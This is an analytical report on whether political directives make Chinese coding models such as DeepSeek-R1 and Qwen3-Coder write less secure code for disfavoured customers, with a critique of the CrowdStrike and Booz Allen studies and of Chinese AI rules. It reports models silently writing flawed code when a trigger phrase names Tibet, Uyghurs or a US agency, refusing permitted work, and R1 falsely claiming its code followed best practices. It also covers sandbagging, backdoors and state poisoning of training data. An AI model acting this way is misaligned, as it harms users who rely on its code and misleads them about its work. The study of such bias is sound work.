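# Deliberate developer or state directives as a cause of targeted output degradation in language models

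## What counts as a deliberate directive, and where one can enter a model

The quality of code written by a large language model can depend on details of the request that are irrelevant to the software, such as who it is for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by an American cybersecurity company, gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers asked R1 for PHP code to handle PayPal payments. When the request named no customer, R1 returned a secure program that was ready to use. When the researchers added "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the same request, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, read user data by an insecure method and produced invalid PHP. R1 also wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

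The Chinese government polices speech about Tibet, so the result raises the suspicion that someone told DeepSeek to make the model do worse work for such customers. CrowdStrike's researchers say they lack the information to explain the difference, and they think such an order is unlikely. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test in May 2026 and says its evidence does not show deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Neither statement rules out an order, because testing a model's output was unlikely to reveal one. Before deciding what evidence would reveal an order, we need to define "degradation" and "deliberate", since each covers several different things.

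### Degradation, refusal and slant

Targeted degradation is lower-quality output for users or purposes of one kind when the task stays the same. To measure it in code, researchers take two prompts that differ only in the named user or purpose, send each many times, and compare the shares of answers that contain a security flaw. The degradation is the difference between those shares, *p*(A) − *p*(B). A single pair of answers like the Tibet pair can illustrate the effect but can't establish it, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. R1 might have written flawed payment code in that run no matter who the prompt named.

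*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the cleanest version of the test, run by Hirundo, a company that sells the removal of political alignment from Chinese models. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named customer. Only the phrase naming the customer changed. It appeared in the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message to set the model's role and rules. Hirundo then attacked every working app with ready-made exploits. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor".

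That figure compares two named customers, so it could arise just as well if the model wrote ordinary code for the Americans and unusually careful code for the Chinese. Ruling that out requires a neutral prompt for comparison. Hirundo included one, and after the researchers added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral customer's.

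The condition that the task stays the same also matters, because some added phrases change what the code should do. A competent programmer would take "in a highly sensitive environment", one of the phrases CrowdStrike tried, as a request for extra care, whereas "based in Tibet" doesn't change the requirements for a payment script.

Some variation between customers is also normal. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and ran an automatic flaw checker over 16,117 programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. The checker flagged between 34 and 71 issues per persona, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. Nearly all were of low severity, and the researchers found no systematic pattern in which personas received them. So about 50% more flaws for one customer than for the neutral user isn't enough to show a real effect. *SecDrift*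 (2026) named the customer's industry instead and found no significant effect on security in either direction. Because naming a customer doesn't reliably make code worse, the results for politically loaded customers are harder to dismiss as noise.

Refusal differs from degradation because the model openly declines the task. A user who is refused can go elsewhere, whereas one who receives plausible but flawed code may use it. Refusals and flaws also don't rise and fall together. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's test, MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of coding tasks on subjects Beijing treats as off-limits, but the largest rise in flaws for a US government user came from Qwen3-Coder, which refused 54%. Kimi K2.5 refused 32% and had the lowest flaw score of the five models tested, below the one American model. Refusals can also distort a flaw rate unless researchers account for them, because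 an empty answer contains no flaws. *SecDrift* recorded lower rates for models such as DeepSeek-R1 that often returned no code.

Models can also give slanted answers to political questions. When reporters asked Alibaba's Qwen whether China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, it replied that there are none and spoke of vocational training centres, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. This kind of fault is tied to a subject and appears whoever is asking. In some models, slant is far more common than refusal. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and found that 97.3% drew a canned answer favourable to China and 2.7% an open refusal. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* measures refusals, shortened answers and inaccurate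 answers separately, which seems the right practice.

The border between slant and degradation is not perfectly sharp. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that some models, including a recent OpenAI image model, insert official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine tasks. This is slant, and it would become targeted degradation only if the work were worse for one kind of user than for another.

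### Four histories behind the same flaw

In this report, a directive is an explicit instruction about how a model should behave, given by a person or body with power over that model. Market incentives don't count, and neither does an engineer's private guess about what a regulator would like. The same gap in flaw rates could still have at least four different histories, and people call more than one of them deliberate.

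The simplest case is an order to make a model do worse work for a chosen group. In an invented example, a ministry instructs a laboratory to train its coding model to leave password checks out of any code it writes for a foreign navy. American officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed that fear.

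Alternatively, someone deliberately orders a model to refuse or slant certain content, and this censorship unintentionally makes its other work worse in a way that nobody foresaw. For example, a regulator might demand approved answers about the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The developer trains the model to give them, and the model's code for Falun Gong websites gets worse without anyone having checked it. CrowdStrike's researchers lean towards an explanation of this type, based on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example produces broad bad behaviour.

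A developer may also know about the side effect and leave it in place. For example, its testers might notice that the model writes weaker code for certain customers, and managers might ship the next version anyway because a repair would take months or annoy the regulator. This case is the hardest to classify, because nobody ordered worse code but managers knowingly accepted it. It has also become more pressing. Since November 2025, companies that train coding models to censor have had a published method for checking their own models for the fault. But a gap that persists in later versions could reflect either ignorance or indifference, because the company may not have run the check.

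Finally, output may be worse for some groups without any relevant directive. A model might learn from old web forums that volunteer groups run amateurish websites, and then imitate the amateurishness when a prompt names such a group. Differences do occur without a known directive. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, several measures of code quality varied with the description of the user, though security flaws showed no pattern.

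The four histories look the same to someone who has only the code. They differ in who said what to whom and in who knew about the result, and flaw rates are only indirect evidence of either.

### Where an instruction can act

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six, from collecting data to updating a product after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. An instruction about behaviour can enter the model at four points in this process.

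The earliest point at which a directive can enter a model is the choice of pretraining data. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, as it learns. A directive at this stage is a decision about what text to leave out or add. Chinese law requires training data, as well as outputs, to reflect "Core Socialist Values".

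A state can also shape training data without contacting the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, match media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. These make up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents. They then gave Llama-2-13b, a model from the American company Meta, additional pretraining on such material. When they compared the retrained model with the original in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time after training on as few as 6,400 documents. The orders in this case went to newspapers, so under the definitions above it belongs with "no relevant order". That classification would change if a state began planting text to sway models, which Waight and colleagues think states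 now have more reason to do.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards. It is the natural place for a directive about behaviour, because the developer specifies behaviour example by example. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter on top, so such a directive might have side effects.

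Training a model to censor a topic also takes few examples. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples, and the small Qwen model they trained on it then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. One employee could add 30 examples, at least to a training set of that size. Companies other than the original developer can also retrain a model. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts to remove its censorship, and another company could as easily add a directive the same way.

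The system prompt acts later, each time someone uses the model. Whoever runs the service writes it, and changes take effect immediately, without training. When Ozerov added a sentence saying that a company in a particular country was using the model, some models answered more favourably to China if the country was mainland China than if it was the United States. That sentence contained no instruction about how to answer. Neither did the Tibet phrase, which CrowdStrike's researchers put in the system prompt themselves. The phrase was a trigger, meaning text whose presence changes the model's behaviour, and not an order from DeepSeek.

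The last place a directive can enter is the serving layer, the software around a model that filters, rewrites or reroutes requests and answers. Lin writes that filters in DeepSeek's official app check both questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply on a sensitive topic. The Chinese state has leverage over this layer because an AI service must register with the internet regulator before its public launch. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

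| Point of entry | Who can put an instruction there | Still in play when researchers run downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer; a state, by law or through media it controls; an employee who handles the data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The developer; a state, by law; a company that retrains the model before deploying it; an employee with access to the examples | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer in its own app; the deploying company in its product; an employee of either | No, the researchers write their own |
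| Serving layer | Whoever hosts the model; a state, through its power over the host; an employee of the host | No |

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The last column of the table depends on the developer having released the weights. Anyone can download, use and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that this lets people run the model outside the developer's app or API (the interface through which other programs send requests to the developer's servers). Doing so avoids the developer's filters and any hidden system prompt, which is why CrowdStrike's team ran the raw R1 weights. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's political censorship persists when someone runs the model privately, whereas users had previously encountered such behaviour mainly in web-based chatbots.

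The source of R1's weaker code is therefore in its weights, and it got there through pretraining or fine-tuning. CrowdStrike traced the fault to the weights by running the raw model, and Hirundo later tried to remove it. Luria claims that Hirundo was the first to show where the behaviour is located and that neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen could do so, which is too strong in CrowdStrike's case.

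Downloaded weights also don't change after release, so any directive that shaped them must have come earlier, and no official can alter a copy on somebody else's machine. With a hosted model, the developer can make changes between one day's test and the next.

A local test can't separate pretraining from fine-tuning, or show that a flaw in the weights is deliberate, since any of the four histories could have put it there. Nor does a clean result rule out degradation elsewhere, because a company could publish sound weights and still serve chosen customers badly from its own servers. Comparing the two routes is more informative. If code for a named customer is worse through the developer's API but not from a local copy of the same version, that points to the system prompt or the serving layer. Booz Allen used both cloud APIs and local copies, but Help Net Security doesn't report their results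 separately. Renting the model from a third party is an intermediate case. Naseh and colleagues queried DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which rules out DeepSeek's own servers as a cause but not Microsoft's.

Outsiders can test closed models only through a hosted service. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in Booz Allen's test, wrote more secure code when the prompt named a US government user. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that improvement came from training or from something on its servers. Lin calls the boundary between the two "empirically opaque" for closed models. The Chinese developers under most suspicion have released their weights, which gives outsiders the best means of locating the fault.

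## Two studies in which the named customer changed the quality of the code

The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's early figures on R1 in September 2025, and CrowdStrike published a full post in November with its method and a list of the phrases it had tried. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces a long extract from the newspaper's story. The two sets of figures look inconsistent, and reconciling them makes the effect of a political phrase look smaller than the headlines suggested. Booz Allen's study followed in May 2026, using newer models and naming the US government as the customer.

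### How CrowdStrike tested R1

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas where security matters, such as database access and cryptography. They sent each task to each model under a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could end with one or two added phrases. One phrase described a customer, such as "for a healthcare provider", and the other a place or group, such as "run by Uyghurs". Counting the prompt with nothing added, they tried 121 wordings. They sent each task five times under each wording, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests per model.

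Besides the raw 671-billion-parameter R1, CrowdStrike tested several other models, including a smaller "distilled" R1, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on the full R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports that its findings carried over to the distilled model almost unchanged, and that the smaller model's biases were often more extreme. Meta, not DeepSeek, did Llama's original pretraining, so training on R1's answers may have been enough to pass the bias on. This inference would be firmer if CrowdStrike had published results for the same Llama model before the retraining, since Llama could have had a bias of its own.

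People couldn't grade that many programs by hand, so CrowdStrike had another language model score each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One human annotator then scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flawed programs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

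That is decent accuracy, but the check was small. With 85 answers spread over 121 wordings, at least 36 wordings had no human-checked answer, so we don't know whether the judge was equally accurate on code for Tibet and code with no named customer. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink a real gap, but a judge that graded more harshly whenever "Falun Gong" appeared in a page title could create a false one. Removing such names from the code before grading would guard against this, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention doing so.

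### Why the two baselines differ

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that R1's efficacy "declined dramatically", which is hard to reconcile with nearly 73% of the programs still passing in the Tibet condition.

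The September figures start higher, at 22.8%, and rise to 42.1% when the customer is the Islamic State. The Decoder described the starting figure, rounded to 23%, as the rate for standard responses. If that description is right, R1's baseline fell by about four points between September and November, although the model hadn't changed.

Slashdot's extract suggests a simpler explanation. In it, 22.8% is the rate for programs that run industrial control systems, the riskiest type of request in the experiment, while the 19% in the November post is the rate when the prompt named no customer. CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed this explanation, and the two publications may also have counted differently, since the post refers to severe vulnerabilities and the newspaper only to flaws.

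If the explanation is right, CrowdStrike's main example overstates the effect of Tibet, because its prompt adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the bare prompt. The better comparison is between the Tibet prompt, at 27.2%, and a prompt about an industrial control system in no particular place, at 22.8%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Nearly half of the published gap would then come from the words "industrial control system", which have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

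### How much chance could explain

CrowdStrike says several phrases produced statistically significant changes, but it doesn't name its test or give any intervals. The design allows a rough calculation. Each wording drew 50 × 5 = 250 answers. When two flaw rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ each come from *n* independent answers, the standard error of their difference (its typical size if only chance were at work) is

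√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

For rates of 19% and 27.2% with *n* = 250, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. The 8.2-point gap is about 2.2 times that (*z* ≈ 2.2). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison.

However, CrowdStrike could compare 120 wordings with the bare prompt. Even if none of them had an effect, chance would produce about three gaps this large in one direction or the other. So the Tibet result is weak evidence if the researchers picked it because it was large. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a *z* of about 3.5, or a gap of roughly 14 points with 250 answers per wording.

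| Comparison | Flawed answers | Gap | Approximate *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet against no customer | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 points | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet against control system with no place named | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 points | 1.1 |
| Control system run by the Islamic State against control system with nobody named | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 points | 3.4 to 4.7 |

The range in the last row comes from refusals. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State. Since 61% and the 42.1% flaw rate add up to more than 100%, the flaw rate presumably covers only the requests R1 answered. That would leave about 98 answers instead of 250 and lower *z* from 4.7 to 3.4.

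The Islamic State gap is therefore the only published one that comes close to the strict threshold, but it's also the least informative about Chinese politics. Western models won't help the Islamic State either, so a worse result for that customer could reflect a tendency most models share. Falun Gong is a better test because R1 refused 45% of requests for it, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike says R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, but among these, it gives an exact flaw rate only for the control system in Tibet.

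These calculations treat the 250 answers as independent, but they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. For a conclusion about those 50 tasks, the formula if anything overstates the error, because some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. But it can understate the error for a conclusion about coding in general. If the Tibet phrase made the code much worse on three tasks and had no effect on the other 47, a different set of 50 tasks might show no effect.

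The baseline is another weak point. If it comes from the single bare prompt, its standard error is about 2.5 points, and a baseline that was low by chance would make all 120 other wordings look worse.

Refusals can also distort the comparison even if nobody makes a mistake. If R1 refused the easy tasks for Falun Gong and attempted the hard ones, its flaw rate would rise even if naming the group made no program worse. Comparing only the tasks that R1 completed under both prompts would avoid this problem. It shouldn't affect the Tibet figure, because the newspaper reported that R1 refused outright only for the Islamic State and Falun Gong.

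CrowdStrike's data may be much stronger than its published example. Its lists contain 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions of a customer and eight places or groups. The total of 121 wordings fits exactly if CrowdStrike used each named organisation alone and combined 12 choices of description (the 11 listed or none) with nine choices of place or group (the eight listed or none) (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). In that case, "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 wordings, and R1 answered 3,000 requests containing it.

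Pooling those answers and comparing them with the 3,000 that had the same customers but no place would cut the standard error to about 1.1 points, so even a gap of 4.4 points would be about four standard errors. It would also reduce the comparisons from 120 to eight, one for each place or group. CrowdStrike may be describing a pooled test like this when it says that mentions of Tibet lead to significantly less secure code. Readers could check the claim if CrowdStrike published the eight pooled rates with their intervals.

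The most important missing figures are the Western models' flaw rates with trigger words. CrowdStrike sent these models the same prompts but published only their flaw rates without trigger words. If a Western model's flaw rate also rose several points when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the cause would probably be something ordinary, such as the distraction of an odd detail. If it didn't, the case for a cause specific to DeepSeek would be much stronger. CrowdStrike presumably has these figures, since it reports sending 30,250 prompts to each model.

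A follow-up experiment did include a neutral comparison. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, in a prompt that combined several triggers. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but in the published example it never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and in 35% of them R1 either didn't hash passwords (scramble them so that a thief can't read them) or hashed them insecurely. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were "by no means as severe". CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it ran either version or how often the fan club's site had the same faults.

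### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) grew out of work for a large commercial customer that wanted to use Chinese models for programming, according to the presenters of the webinar accompanying the firm's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. Staff noticed odd behaviour while testing one of the models, so the firm designed a wider experiment to find out whether it was a one-off.

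Booz Allen's team tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for *What's in America's Code?*. The report's technical appendix describes eight tasks, in which models wrote new programs, added features to existing ones or audited a program containing ten planted flaws. The team borrowed CrowdStrike's sentence about a helpful assistant and tried 27 endings, from "for a United States federal agency" to "for a local restaurant". It scored the programs using automatic code analysis, pattern matching and a language model's review.

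| Model | Change in flaw score when the customer was a US agency | Refusals of US government tasks that touch on China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 0 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals for any of these changes and doesn't state how many programs each one is based on. The appendix reports 3,389 runs, whereas the main report says "more than 2,800". The team scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for flaws and attributes the shortfall to refusals, but refusals don't seem frequent enough to explain it. 70% of all runs went unscored, while the five refusal rates in the table average 35%, and those come from prompts on politically sensitive work. Perhaps some tasks, such as auditing, produced no new code to score.

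How much these percentages mean depends on the sample size. The team repeated key tests up to 15 times. Suppose, for illustration, that each model wrote 15 programs for the neutral prompt and 15 for the US agency, and that the neutral programs averaged two flaws each. Qwen3-Coder would then have gone from 30 flaws to 69. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 10, so an increase of 39 would be hard to attribute to chance. MiniMax would have gone from 30 to 36, DeepSeek's 5% difference would amount to one or two flaws, and Claude's 18% improvement would be a drop of about five. Those changes would all be too small to distinguish from chance.

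Flaws tend to cluster in bad programs, so the real uncertainty would be larger. On these assumptions, Booz Allen has good evidence about one model, Qwen3-Coder. Its headline claim that three of the four Chinese models got worse also depends on MiniMax and DeepSeek. The firm's press release goes further and says that three models produced "significantly more vulnerable code", including DeepSeek with its 5% increase. Only Qwen3-Coder's change clearly exceeds the patternless variation between users in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*.

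The way the team chose its sample sizes adds to the problem. One presenter said in the webinar that when the testing software finds a "directional" difference, it runs more tests than originally planned to establish statistical significance. This is a sensible way to explore, but the final figure can mislead if it includes the first batch, because the software selects comparisons whose first batch showed a gap, which may be partly due to chance. Using only the later runs would remove this bias, but Booz Allen doesn't say whether it did so.

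Neither the report nor the appendix gives a formula for the flaw score, and a percentage change in the score isn't the same as a change in the share of programs with a flaw. The appendix refers once to "vulnerability density", which suggests a count of flaws relative to the amount of code. One presenter said that Claude wrote more code for a US agency and that the Chinese models wrote less. If the score is a density, a shorter program with the same number of flaws would score worse, so program length could explain some of the change in score.

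It is also unclear which prompts produced the changes. According to the chart, the comparison is between the baseline and the phrase naming a US federal agency. But according to the appendix, the tasks of writing, auditing and modifying code used longer descriptions instead of such phrases. The American description is of an engineer at a defence contractor who follows named federal security standards and takes pride in hardened code. The neutral one is of a senior engineer and includes no guidance on security. If the results came from these descriptions, Claude may have written better code simply because it followed the security instructions, and Qwen3-Coder's worse code would be more surprising.

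The published results also can't show whether "US" or "government" made the difference. A government customer of any nationality might prompt a model to write a more elaborate program, with more room for flaws. One of the 27 endings named a Chinese central government agency, and four described harmless customers such as a hobby photographer, but Booz Allen doesn't publish flaw rates for these five. The rates for the harmless customers would show how much the score varies for non-political reasons, and the rate for the Chinese agency would show whether nationality matters.

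Scores from the audit task are also missing. They might have been the study's clearest result, because the team knew in advance which ten flaws each model should have found.

Finally, this study provides less evidence than CrowdStrike's about whether the fault lies in the models themselves. The main report lists both cloud access and locally hosted models, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and hadn't run them locally. If so, other software on the servers hosting the models could have contributed to the differences.

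### The refusals and their Russian counterparts

Booz Allen tested refusals with a separate set of 20 prompts, and the basic design of this test was good. Each prompt asked for work that a US agency might want done, such as a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group. A mirror version replaced China with Russia and was otherwise the same. A model that refuses only the China version is responding to the subject of China, while one that refuses both may be refusing military or intelligence work in general.

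The reported results contradict each other. The appendix states that every Chinese company's model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". If that were true, all four models would have the same refusal rate, which would be 100% if the published rates cover only the prompts about China, or 55% if they cover the whole set of 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. The published rates run from 8% to 80%. DeepSeek V4-Pro must have accepted most of the prompts about China, and if the rates cover the whole set, MiniMax must have refused some of those about Russia. The presenters' softer phrase in the webinar, "every time or almost every time", doesn't fit an 8% rate either.

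Two of the prompts about China, one for a whistleblower app and one for a secure messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, also have no Russian counterpart in the list. Booz Allen prints the whistleblower prompt as the example beside its chart of refusal rates.

The differences between models are large enough that the Chinese models very probably do refuse such work more often than Claude, which refused 2%. But the Russian prompts are a control only for refusals. According to the appendix, Russian versions of the prompts confirm that the behaviour is specific to China, yet none of its 27 endings or five longer descriptions mentions Russia. The main report mentions a Russian defence contractor among the simulated users but gives no results for it. So Booz Allen has published no evidence that Qwen3-Coder's flaws are specific to American customers.

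### What the two firms and their critics say about intent

In September, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Washington Post three possible explanations: sabotage under government directives, uneven training data, and the model inferring on its own that rebellious regions should get bad code. By November, CrowdStrike considered sabotage unlikely and thought an unintended side effect of political training was a more likely explanation. Its November post contains no experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations, so the change reflects the researchers' judgement of what is plausible.

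Booz Allen also says it has no proof of intent, and it reports that the models didn't generate backdoors. In the webinar, Brad Medairy, who heads its national cybersecurity business, said he didn't think the firm was asserting "a nefarious reason". His colleague Justin Page agreed and compared the models to a builder who used weak mortar in a castle wall but didn't put a secret gate in it. Another presenter, asked about the root cause, said it was hard to say.

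The firm's wording often implies more than this. The report describes the flaws as "highly obfuscated" and says that ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft", a word usually applied to spies. The appendix refers to "sandbagged code", which implies that a model held back deliberately. A flaw that is hard to spot isn't evidence that somebody hid it, since programmers make subtle mistakes by accident.

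Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims lacked support. He said the prompts contained unnecessary political or institutional keywords, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to name their employer this way. He also thought Booz Allen had published too little evidence to verify its causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general.

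Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in testing. In the webinar, a presenter argued that ordinary developers do write such prompts, for example when a start-up asks for a login page and mentions a government contract. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher whom Fox News also interviewed, pointed out that users may not need to mention the customer. Coding agents read whole projects, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

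Booz Allen and Heim make the stronger argument about realism. An artificial prompt can still reveal what a model has learned, although how often people write such prompts affects how much harm the fault does in practice. Olejnik's doubt about causation is harder to answer. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from coding prompts and concluded that phrasing affects the security of the resulting code. An added phrase could therefore change the code for reasons unrelated to its political meaning, so the unpublished results for restaurants and photographers are very important.

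Heim found the study credible and its overall findings unsurprising, but he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately built in these triggers. He expected the difference in security to be modest in practice. DeepSeek hadn't answered the Washington Post when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, and none of the four Chinese companies responded to Fox News.

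Both firms profit from concern about AI security. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its post ends with an offer of a free trial. Meyers used the finding to warn of a "supply-chain risk" and coined the term "Loyal Language Model" (quoted in Underhill, 2025, *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*). Booz Allen has a more direct interest because, as Help Net Security notes, it sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government. In its report, it asks the same government to ban untrusted models and develop ways of evaluating foreign ones.

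These interests give both firms a reason to lead with their most alarming numbers, though they don't make the measurements wrong. Neither firm has published the comparisons that could make the effect look ordinary.

### The lack of an independent repeat

No independent group appears to have repeated either study with the same models and prompts. Booz Allen came closest to repeating CrowdStrike's, reusing the PayPal task and the phrase about a financial institution in Tibet, but it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of R1 and published no flaw rate for that combination. It says only that topics such as Taiwanese independence led either to strong refusals or to "noticeably more vulnerable code".

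Tom's Hardware reports that in CrowdStrike's test, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, whereas Booz Allen found that DeepSeek's later model did slightly worse for a US agency. The later change was so small that the two results may not conflict, but they don't support the idea that DeepSeek's models consistently give Americans worse code.

The result for Qwen3-Coder has better support. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) also reports a test by Hirundo that found an effect in the same direction when the customer was a US defence contractor, though Hirundo too has something to sell. Hirundo's figure of 19% counts apps that attackers could actually break into, so it can't be compared directly with Booz Allen's 130%.

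An outside group could check the Qwen3-Coder result fairly easily, since Booz Allen's appendix prints the writing tasks and the wording about a US federal agency in full, and the model's weights are public. CrowdStrike's test would be harder to repeat exactly because the company published its list of phrases but not its 50 tasks.

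## What Chinese law asks of developers

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for R1's weaker code is that political training, done to meet China's content rules, had an unintended side effect. A more suspicious reader could infer from the same rules that the state ordered the weaker code. Both inferences depend on what the rules require, whom they cover and how officials check that a model complies.

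### The Interim Measures

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 4(1) requires providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content such as incitement to subversion or separatism, material that harms the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information".

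The prohibitions in Article 4(1) apply to the content of an answer. A payment script for a bank in Tibet contains nothing prohibited, so the article gives a developer no reason to make its model refuse the request or write the script badly.

Article 4(2) requires companies to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, train models and provide services. It names ethnicity, faith, nationality and region among the grounds. On a plain reading, this covers giving worse code to Uyghurs, to a company in Tibet or to Americans. The government is unlikely to treat Falun Gong as a protected faith, because it bans the group as a cult.

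An order to degrade code by ethnicity or region would contradict the anti-discrimination clause in China's published law. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 4(5), which asks providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. The government could ignore the clause, though, and its treatment of Uyghurs gives little reason to rely on it.

Article 14 is the closest the Measures come to permitting worse service. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act, and "limiting functions" is one of the options. Since Falun Gong is illegal in mainland China, a provider could probably use this article against a user it discovered building the group's website, but it would also have to keep records and report the case. Secretly leaving a password check out of the user's code doesn't seem to count as limiting functions. The article also provides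 no basis for giving worse service to a bank in Tibet, which is doing nothing illegal.

The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a coding model that a Chinese company sold only abroad would fall outside them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, serve both markets. If a company trains one set of weights for everyone to avoid the cost of a second version, foreign users get a model built to Chinese domestic rules, even though the Measures don't require this.

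### How officials test a model

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies register a product with a local office instead if it only calls a model that someone else has filed, and they had registered another 955 products this way.

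The Measures don't explain how to pass the assessment. In February 2024, a national standards committee addressed this with SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The national standard took effect on 1 November 2025.

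The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which made three of the four Chinese models in Booz Allen's test, know the standard because they helped to draft it.

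The standard lists 31 risks. Eight restate the banned content in Article 4(1) and nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the rest concern business ethics and personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply only to sensitive services such as medical advice, financial information and automatic control. Insecure code isn't on the list by name.

Developers have to keep these risks out of the training data as well as the answers. Before collecting text from a source, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter everything it has collected. When an assessor reads at least 4,000 items by hand, at least 96% should be acceptable. Companies that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio.

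To test the finished model, the assessor draws on three banks of questions, which the developer must update at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | How an insecure program would score |
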